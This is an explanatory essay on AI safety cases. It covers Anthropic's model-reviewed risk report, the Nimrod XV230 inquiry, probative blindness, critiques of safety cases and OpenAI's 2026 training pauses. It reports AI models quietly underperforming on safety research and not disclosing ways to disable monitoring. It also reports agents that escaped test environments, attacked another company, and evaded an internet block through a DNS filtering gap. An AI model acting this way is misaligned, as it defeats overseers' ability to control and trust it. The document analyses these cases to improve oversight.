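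Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. A person reading one a minute would have needed about 85 working years to review them. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But it could not catch incidents that the first scan missed, and the earlier gap was discovered because people were preparing to show the evidence to an outsider.

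Anthropic used a similar division of labour for the human feedback platforms. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people sent during the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

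Reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not the harmful exchanges the model missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help only a little. If 3,000 random exchanges contained nothing harmful, reviewers could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand was harmful, but among 133 million exchanges that could still mean nearly 133,000 harmful ones. A more practical test is to add harmful examples in secret and count how many the model flags.

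### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also had a model review part of its August risk report and printed the result in the misalignment section, after its own overall assessment. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and its codebase, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

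Claude began by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It described the section as candid and largely faithful to the record, then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for excluding data, on which the report relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
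- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about alignment, although a less detailed account could have been published.

A model that has seen a test in training may behave well on it for that reason alone, so the leaked evaluations weaken Anthropic's claim that its alignment tests would reveal severe and widespread misalignment. The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

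These findings are better than a check for contradictions would produce. The criticism of the redaction is especially useful because readers of the public report could not have made it. Claude also had access to records that Jurkovic and colleagues lacked.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. Quick challenges are of limited use if the developer has no time to answer them. In the earlier calculation, halving each reading to 6.5 working days would allow three readings and two replies between releases (49.5 of the 51 days). Even if reading took no time, only three replies would fit.

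### Can a model judge its own developer?

The obvious objection to Claude's review is that Claude was not independent. Anthropic trained the model, chose the question and decided what to publish. Mythos 5 was also one of the main models the section covered. If it had been severely misaligned, it would have had a reason to approve an argument that it was safe.

Claude's approval is very weak evidence about misalignment, because an honest model would call a sound report faithful and a deceptive one probably would too. People can check Claude's criticisms, however. If the records show that evaluations leaked into the training data, the criticism is valid whatever the model's motives were. Valid criticism still does not prove good faith, since a deceptive model could raise a few real but minor faults and leave out a fatal one.

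OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A reviewer should therefore not assume that a capable model has tried its best to find faults.

Anthropic's report gives another reason for caution about using models as reviewers. According to thezvi, there were simple ways to disable the company's monitoring of its models, but Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models did not mention them when Anthropic asked them to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses. The models either failed to find these important defeaters or withheld them, and their answers alone cannot show which. If they failed to find them, it is at least reassuring that they could not have exploited them. A METR staff member who attacked the same monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

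A model from another company would have less connection to the developer, but it might share the same blind spots, since AI companies train their models on similar text in similar ways. The developer might also refuse to send confidential records to a competitor's model. The developer could avoid that problem by letting the reviewers run an open-weight model on its own computers. The reviewers should choose the model, write its instructions, and test it on cases with planted faults, including faults that would embarrass the developer.

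### The work that still needs people

Language models can now search records, compare versions of a case, check its wording and propose defeaters. People still have to find out what the records omit. A model with access to the messages of M's developer could find a written announcement of the shutdown drill's date. If a manager had instead mentioned the date over lunch, someone would need to interview the staff to find out. An interviewer can also notice that two people describe the same safeguard differently.

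People also need to judge the replies to serious challenges. A model can report that the developer ran the promised drill, and may point out that the date was predictable. But a named reviewer should decide whether the drill settles the doubt, because the developer, the board and the public can ask that person to explain the decision. For the same reason, a named reviewer should decide whether to accept a remaining doubt or agree to a redaction.

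Decisions about how much harm is tolerable and who should bear the risk belong to the people with authority over the system and, for the largest harms, to governments, because a model cannot find the answers in the evidence. They can make most of these decisions before a new model exists, which leaves more of the 72 days for checking whether the model meets the standard.

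## How does a safety case turn into paperwork?

A named reviewer is little use if that person never reads the safety case. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An independent adviser had signed off the Nimrod's completed safety case, but the case had become a compliance deliverable, a document that is produced to satisfy a rule or promise and has no effect on what the organisation decides.

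Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run back along the fuselage into a bay that contained a very hot air duct. Design changes to the aircraft in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created this danger. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, notes that XV230 had been correctly maintained and flown. The safety case was the best chance to find the design flaw.

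Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's executive summary, which describes how the safety case was accepted. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, numbered H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable".

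QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and then approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". Opening the reports would have shown that much of the work was unfinished.

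The case also contained factual errors. The Military Aviation Authority lists these among others:

| What the authors wrote | What was true of the aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A system detects and puts out fires in this zone | The zone had neither detection nor suppression | Anyone who inspected the bay |
| The hot duct is in use only when the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout flight | The crew |
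| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Maintenance staff |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. If the rate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. But the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods took no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

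Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing its safety case therefore saw their job as documenting something everyone already knew. But a good record is weak evidence that a rare accident won't happen. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the inquiry's point that, judging by past incidents alone, the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could also have seemed safe the day before they were destroyed.

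The MOD was also short of money and attention. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, describes a target to cut the output costs of the MOD's logistics organisation by 20% in about five years. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

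### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that authors would start by managing risk instead of assuming safety. The armed services or their regulator would write the cases themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Each aircraft type would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by one risk register. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority.

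He summed up the qualities of a good case in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He had seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

The problem with the Nimrod safety case was that outsiders wrote it, so asking for "home-grown" safety cases doesn't rule out outside review. AI developers mostly avoid that problem because they already write their own safety cases, but they can still fail to consult the people who know how the system works in practice. For example, the engineers who use M every day could have pointed out that it can install software.

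Haddon-Cave's report did not end the problem, even in the organisation it was written for. Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD considered the new name, "risk case", and rejected it. The Military Aviation Authority still defines a safety case in almost the same words as before, and it acknowledges that military safety cases are too often collections of evidence with no coherent argument linking it to the claim.

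The problem also arose outside the armed forces. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. A former railway inspector told him that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An external reviewer of an AI safety case could make the same mistake by confirming that the developer ran every planned test without asking whether those were the right tests.

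### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, named this kind of failure "probative blindness". It occurs when safety work reassures people without giving them knowledge that would justify the reassurance. They find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

In the Nimrod's case, it developed roughly as follows:

1. Those involved already believed that the aircraft was safe, so they expected the safety case to confirm it.
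2. The authors collected old design documents and did little fresh analysis. This work would probably have produced a reassuring document whether the aircraft was safe or not.
3. The MOD team and QinetiQ took the document's existence as a sign that someone had done the analysis, and checked less themselves.
4. Their approval gave everyone else another reason for confidence, although it rested on no new information.
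5. When a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody considered what this meant for the safety case.

A short calculation shows how little such an approval can be worth. Suppose managers are 90% sure that an aircraft is safe. They commission a review that would pass 98% of safe aircraft, and the aircraft passes. How confident they should now be depends on how often the review would also pass an unsafe one:

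P(safe | pass) = (0.9 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × q)

Here q is the chance that an unsafe aircraft passes. If q is 10%, the managers can be about 99% sure that an aircraft that passes is safe. If q is 95%, they should be only 90.3% sure, almost exactly as sure as they were before it passed. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so managers who don't know q may feel 99% sure either way.

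Peter Bishop, a safety engineer at Adelard, described the idea more simply as people "ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence". In a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan* (Bishop, 2014), he suggested that it could well apply to that fire, but he did not analyse the case in the post.

Probative blindness is easy to over-diagnose in hindsight. After an accident, any activity that gave reassurance looks worthless, even a careful test that missed the problem by bad luck. Showing that an activity was blind requires evidence that it would have given reassurance whatever the facts were. That evidence is unusually good for the Nimrod, because QinetiQ approved reports it had not read.

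Expert opinion can also raise confidence more than it should. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that using experts, consulting several of them and combining their answers with a formal technique all make a safety analysis feel more reliable. None of these steps shows that the experts can judge the risk in question. Developers who ask their own staff how capable a model is face the same problem.

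### Leveson's argument against safety cases

Haddon-Cave thought that safety cases, properly used, were "invaluable". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that the trouble starts with the task itself. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, sets out her main criticisms. They fit together into an argument like this:

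1. The author of a safety case is asked to show that a system is safe, and so begins with the conclusion.
2. People who begin with a conclusion are prone to confirmation bias.
3. Authors often write the case after the system is finished, when a serious fault would be very expensive to fix. This increases the pressure to find the system safe.
4. If the organisation needs the document mainly to meet a requirement, nobody has much reason to correct the result.
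5. A finished safety case can therefore look convincing even when the system is dangerous.

The Nimrod case fits every step of the argument. BAE Systems wrote the safety case more than 30 years after the first Nimrod entered service, to meet a new regulation, and everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe. But one disaster cannot show how often the argument holds. Whether the first and third premises hold also depends on how an organisation uses safety cases. It can ask the author to find out whether a system is safe, and have the work start while the system is still being designed.

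The second premise is the hardest to avoid, because it applies to people in general. One contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* wanted to use the word "bias" more narrowly. Everyone acts on an accepted safety case as though it were true, the contributor wrote, and this is a bias only if the case misrepresents the world. Accepting a case because it is long is also a bias. A developer's confidence in its safety case is therefore not a fault in itself, and the reviewer needs to find out what that confidence is based on.

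### Is the fault in the method or in its use?

York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). They say that engineers don't always leave the safety case until the end of development, and that research since the 1990s has urged them to write it alongside the design. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

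Defenders of safety cases can also cite Haddon-Cave, who concluded that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. Hawkins takes this as evidence that safety cases are crucial. But a skilled hazard analysis without a safety case might have found the hot duct too, which weakens the inference. Hawkins himself thinks that ineffective safety cases greatly outnumber good ones. If he is right, defenders need to explain how ordinary teams under ordinary pressure can produce good ones.

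In 2008, the year before Haddon-Cave's report, Tim Kelly published an article on seven traps in safety cases. Kelly thought the biggest might be the belief that a safety case is a document, which leads people to produce a document instead of an argument. Another is the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers discover a problem when redesign is already too expensive and write an excuse for it ("X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..."). A third is an imbalance of skills, in which an organisation trains people to write safety cases but not to criticise them.

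Another reply to Leveson is that people using other methods also seek confirmation. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe this as a typical human tendency that organisations must work continuously to override. An engineer filling in a risk table or checking a design against a standard can also see what they expect to see. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

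This reply helps only if the alternatives are equally vulnerable, and some may be less so. If a rule requires fire suppression in every bay with fuel and a hot duct, an inspector can look and see whether each bay complies. Such a rule is harder to argue around than a claim that the risk is tolerable. But rules like this work less well for AI, because the technology changes quickly and nobody yet knows which rules would prevent the worst outcomes.

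### York's method for building in challenge

Hawkins's answer is to change how people write safety cases. The 2025 method has six stages, and authors go through the first four repeatedly as the argument grows:

1. Develop one layer of the argument about risk.
2. Identify possible challenges to that layer, now or in the future.
3. Choose a way to address each challenge.
4. Carry it out, then return to the first stage for the next layer.
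5. Submit the safety case to independent review, more than once if necessary.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the case when something changes.

Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The example starts with the claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and defines each term. It then breaks the claim down into three hazards from the pump's hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The next step, before going any further, is to look for challenges. One might be whether whoever compiled the log had spoken to any patients. At this stage the claim is a proposal to test, and a challenge can still change the pump's design.

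The method also separates three kinds of argument that authors often mix together. The risk argument may contain only claims about the system's direct role in causing or preventing a hazard. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust part of the risk argument, such as the quality of a testing tool. An operational argument covers how people will use the system. Markers on the diagram show where each supporting argument attaches, so a reader can follow the risk argument on its own.

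This separation might have helped with the Nimrod. "The hot duct is in use only when the engines start" is a claim about operation, so under Hawkins's method it would have gone to the people who fly the aircraft, and any of them could have corrected it. Similarly, the claim that M's staff would catch an attack in time should go to the staff on the night shift.

The method does not fully answer Leveson's criticism. The people who write the safety case may also look for challenges to it in the second stage, and they could list only those they know how to answer. An organisation that only wants paperwork could complete all six stages mechanically. Independent review is therefore still necessary. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified example but does not test whether it produces better safety cases than ordinary practice.

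### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown that safety cases do more for safety than the same money and effort spent another way. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on this question. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, identified seven claims about the value of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they improve the allocation of responsibility. But it drew only on published literature, little of it systematic and empirical, and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience.

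Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases and went well. Habli and his co-authors call these publications "little more than detailed anecdotes". The projects differ so much that they are very hard to compare, and a project that went well with a safety case might have gone well without one. In 2020 Graydon turned the general claims into narrower hypotheses that researchers could test, but the York group thought that these hypotheses did not form a coherent whole and that they left out the type of system and its setting.

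Lack of interest only partly explains the gap. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company wants to pay for safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods on the same system. Serious accidents are also too rare for researchers to compare accident rates easily. If safety cases halved the accident rate, researchers comparing equally large groups of systems with and without them would need to observe around 70 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. If systems without safety cases had one accident per 100,000 hours of operation, each group would have to run for nearly five million hours. For AI catastrophes, collecting such data would mean waiting for the very accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent.

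Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore want researchers to study how safety cases affect people's work. One theory is that writing the argument by hand makes engineers understand their system better. A rival theory is that it takes time from more useful safety work and leaves engineers with unwarranted confidence. Researchers could observe teams at work to see which theory fits better. The answer would matter for AI developers that let language models draft their safety cases, because they would lose any benefit that comes from the effort of writing.

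This gap in the evidence is a reason to distrust any claim that an AI system is safer because it has a safety case. It doesn't justify abandoning safety cases, since the same researchers point out that almost no safety method has better evidence. The strongest support at present is practitioners' experience, but the Nimrod's engineers and managers were experienced too.

### What AI developers have left out

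AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their history in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification works only if AI safety cases use the methods that made the earlier ones useful. They fear that AI safety cases could otherwise become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

In the older industries, according to Feakins and colleagues, the argument in a safety case comes out of a long process of managing risk. Engineers identify the hazards, remove those they can, and make the rest less likely or less severe. They record what they did and what risk remains. A named person, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues find this process thin or missing in most AI safety cases.

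M's developer could follow the older order and first try to remove the hazard by giving M no route to the payment system. If M needs that route for its work, the developer could add a guard program to make a large loss less likely and payment limits to make it less severe. The risk owner would then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. M's original safety case began much later in this sequence, with tests of whether M could carry out an attack.

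Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life, such as one for the first stage of training and another for release. For example, developers can limit what a model reveals about chemical weapons by changing its training data, training it to refuse requests or adding filters later. If the measure at one stage is weak, the others must do more, and a reader who sees only one stage cannot judge the overall protection. They sketch a single argument that covers development, release and later use, and that addresses both weapons-related abilities and the danger of a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

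Feakins and colleagues recommend deciding how much risk to accept by the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, the risk owner may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer applying ALARP would still ask what the next reduction would cost, even though the rate is already small.

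ALARP is less helpful for the largest harms. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of human extinction would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but the same problem seems to arise under ALARP. If the harm is infinite, even a tiny reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no cost is disproportionate and the developer could never release anything that carried the risk. Someone still has to set a tolerable probability, as in the earlier example of one in ten million a year.

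Their criticism of current AI safety cases is persuasive, especially about hazards and remaining risk, where the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found similar gaps. It is less clear that older practice protects against paper safety. The Nimrod's safety case had numbered hazards, ratings for many of them, a team responsible for accepting risk and an independent adviser. An AI developer could have all of these and still approve a dangerous model if the people who sign the safety case do not read the reports, or if the people who run the system never see the claims about how it works.

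## What would show that a safety case informed a decision?

A safety case informs a decision only if some finding in it would have changed that decision. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading its supporting reports, so nothing in those reports could have changed QinetiQ's decision.

A finding might affect the decision whether to release a model, but it might also delay the release, limit who can use the model or lead the developer to add a safeguard. In the third round of M's review, three successful attacks led the developer to install the guard program. If the developer had already planned to install it, the attacks would have changed the safety case without changing the decision.

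### How much is a review worth?

Suppose a company has a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe. The company gains 1 if it releases a safe model, loses 5 if it releases an unsafe one, and gets 0 if it holds the model back. Without a review, release is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so the company releases the model. Now add a review that flags 70% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The last two columns of the table below multiply each probability by the resulting gain or loss.

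| Model and result | Probability | If the company obeys flags | If it ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no flag | 0.81 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| Safe, flag | 0.09 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Unsafe, no flag | 0.03 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Unsafe, flag | 0.07 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Total | 1 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The review adds 0.26 if the company obeys the flags and nothing if it ignores them, however good the reviewers are.

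Holding back a flagged model makes sense here because a flag raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 44% (0.07/0.16), and release stops being worthwhile once that chance reaches one in six. To raise it that far, a flag has to be at least 1.8 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. If the review flagged 15% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, the ratio would be only 1.5, and a conscientious board would be right to release a flagged model. A safety case can therefore fail the test because its evidence is weak, as well as because the board ignores it.

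Findings can also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. If the model had a 30% chance of being unsafe, releasing it without a review would lose 0.8 on average, so a careful company would wait. If the original review then raised no flag, the chance would drop to 12.5% and the company could release it.

Outsiders have trouble applying the test because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the original example, 84% of models get no flag, and without a flag, a company that obeys its reviewers acts exactly like one that ignores them. Even after five releases, there is a 42% chance (0.84⁵) that no model has been flagged.

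### Signs an outsider can look for

Since outsiders can rarely observe the alternative, they have to look for indirect signs. A company can fake all of them to some extent.

| Sign | What to look for | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision and decider | The choice that the case supports, and a person with the power to refuse | Name a committee that always agrees with the chief executive |
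| A date before the decision | Proof that the decider had the full case while refusal was still possible | Finish the case on time, but only after promising customers a launch date |
| Failure conditions fixed in advance | A dated list of results that would stop or limit the release | Choose results that are very unlikely, or revise the list later |
| Recorded changes | Narrower claims or new safeguards that trace back to a finding | Leave easy faults in the draft, or credit the review with changes already planned |
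| Answered dissent | A written objection, a reply to its substance, and the name of whoever judged the reply | Choose a mild dissenter |
| Upkeep after release | Revisions when new facts undermine a claim | Change the date and the version number |
| Leaders who know the weakest point | A decider who can explain where the argument is most likely to fail | Rehearse an answer about a harmless weakness |

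A sign is stronger evidence the more it costs the company. Naming a decider costs nothing, while a missed launch date may cost millions. The last sign is the easiest to check. If M's chief executive said that the weakest point was the separation between M and the guard, an outsider could tell that the executive had not followed the case, because the reviewer had tested that separation. A better answer would be that nobody has run an unannounced drill.

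Some of these signs, such as named decision-makers and a condition set in advance, appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

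Evidence that someone has used such powers is rarer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the nonprofit's control over OpenAI, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Kolter described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and said requests for more information had caused other delays. This is the strongest public sign that oversight has changed release decisions at OpenAI. But the public doesn't know which models these were, or whether the committee acted on a safety case, a single test result or something else.

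### Google DeepMind's case: release or research?

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case could not tell whether the company had used it to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published case shows few of the signs in the table, and it does not name a decision or who would make it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends adding a sub-argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, which would have served as a failure condition.

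The company's rules can also help show whether a safety case informed a decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of AI companies' policies, reports that Google DeepMind allows general deployment of a model that has crossed a danger threshold only if a governance body approves a safety case. The scheming case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the dangerous abilities in question, so the rule probably did not make the model's release depend on the case.

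The case does best on upkeep, because Google DeepMind repeated many of the tests on two later models and published less reassuring results. On balance, the case looks like research that the company also cited to support a release it would have made anyway. Google DeepMind could correct that impression by disclosing when the people who decided on the release received the case and what they would have done if the model had passed the stealth tests.

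### Were Anthropic's reviews finished in time?

Anthropic's August risk report covers Mythos 5, which the company released in June, so the report came too late to inform that release. It could still inform other decisions, such as whether to keep the model available, but readers would need to know which of those decisions were open when Anthropic's leaders received it.

Anthropic's internal reviews of Mythos Preview and Model 2 were brief, but they came before wide use inside the company. Anthropic first used Model 2 in places with better controls. It may have done so because of the review, or it may have planned to all along. A dated note from before the review, listing where Anthropic intended to use the model, would show which explanation is right.

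### OpenAI's training guidelines

OpenAI has proposed moving the decision earlier, from release to training. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at tasks. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

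A detailed account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The training team writes a safety case. It explains how training discourages misaligned behaviour, how sandboxes (closed computing environments) contain the model, and how monitors would catch it misbehaving.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
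3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately activates a plan to pause all the affected training.

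IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and incident response, and that their performance reviews should reflect this. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training should pause automatically.

As written, this procedure has most of the signs in the table. The biggest change from the Preparedness Framework is the veto, which lets a single senior reviewer stop a run. Under that framework, leadership could reject a safety recommendation.

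But three vetoes may protect less than they seem to. If each reviewer would independently stop 30% of unsafe runs, together they would stop about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If all three read the same document and share its assumptions, the figure could be close to 30%. A leader whose performance review depends on the safety case also has a reason to make it look correct even if it isn't, as well as a reason to make it accurate.

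The written dissent depends on staff feeling able to write a harsh one. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their own recent dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They wrote that staff had previously been able to disagree openly but no longer knew where the limits were. The letter gives only their side, and they do not claim that OpenAI fired them for objecting to a safety case. Still, their dismissal may make the next employee who has to write a dissent more careful.

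When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

### Did a safety case stop OpenAI's training?

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The sequence of events suggests that incidents were the main cause, along with a capability threshold in the first pause.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
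| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation but advise that they need not stop it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI determines that Astra, a forthcoming model, may have Critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
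| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest run |
| 20 September | A research model gets around a block on internet access |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes the guidelines |
| 1 October | Training resumes |

The first entry is an example of an ignored flag. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. Not For Private Gain reports the responders' advice that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

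OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to that incident and to the preliminary evidence about Astra. It does not mention a safety case. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold.

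The first pause gives some support to setting conditions in advance, because OpenAI had set the threshold before it built Astra and slowed down when Astra seemed to reach it. But Not For Private Gain points out that the framework did not specify the safeguards such a model would need, so OpenAI had to devise them as it went. In August, Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

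OpenAI paused training a second time because of the escape on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the fixes OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

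A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Eight days after the escape, OpenAI published guidelines that call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an alert. That rule alone would not have stopped this run, because someone had acknowledged the alert. A dissent writer could usefully ask what happens when a person acknowledges an alert but the shutdown fails.

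The decision to resume is more interesting. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI's promise to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to TechSpot, the company planned to validate its fixes and do more adversarial testing first, and would not resume training the model that had escaped. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the escape, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) connects it to the security work.

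The guidelines were three days old, so OpenAI could have used its new procedure for that decision. It does not appear to have published a safety case for the restart, a dissent or a record of who approved it. So there is good evidence that OpenAI will stop training after its safeguards fail, but none yet that it would stop because a written safety argument failed. The pauses were also expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

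### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws could make the link between safety cases and decisions depend less on a company's goodwill. The European Union and two American states have rules for the developers of the most capable models, though none requires a safety case by name.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against these developers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
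| Main documents | A safety framework, and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | A public safety framework, and a public report with each new model | Largely the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

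The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to show whether a safety case informed a decision. In the model report, a developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Developers must normally complete the report before putting the model on the market, and must update it if they have reason to think something has undermined the justification. These requirements match several of the signs in the table, but the full report goes to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary.

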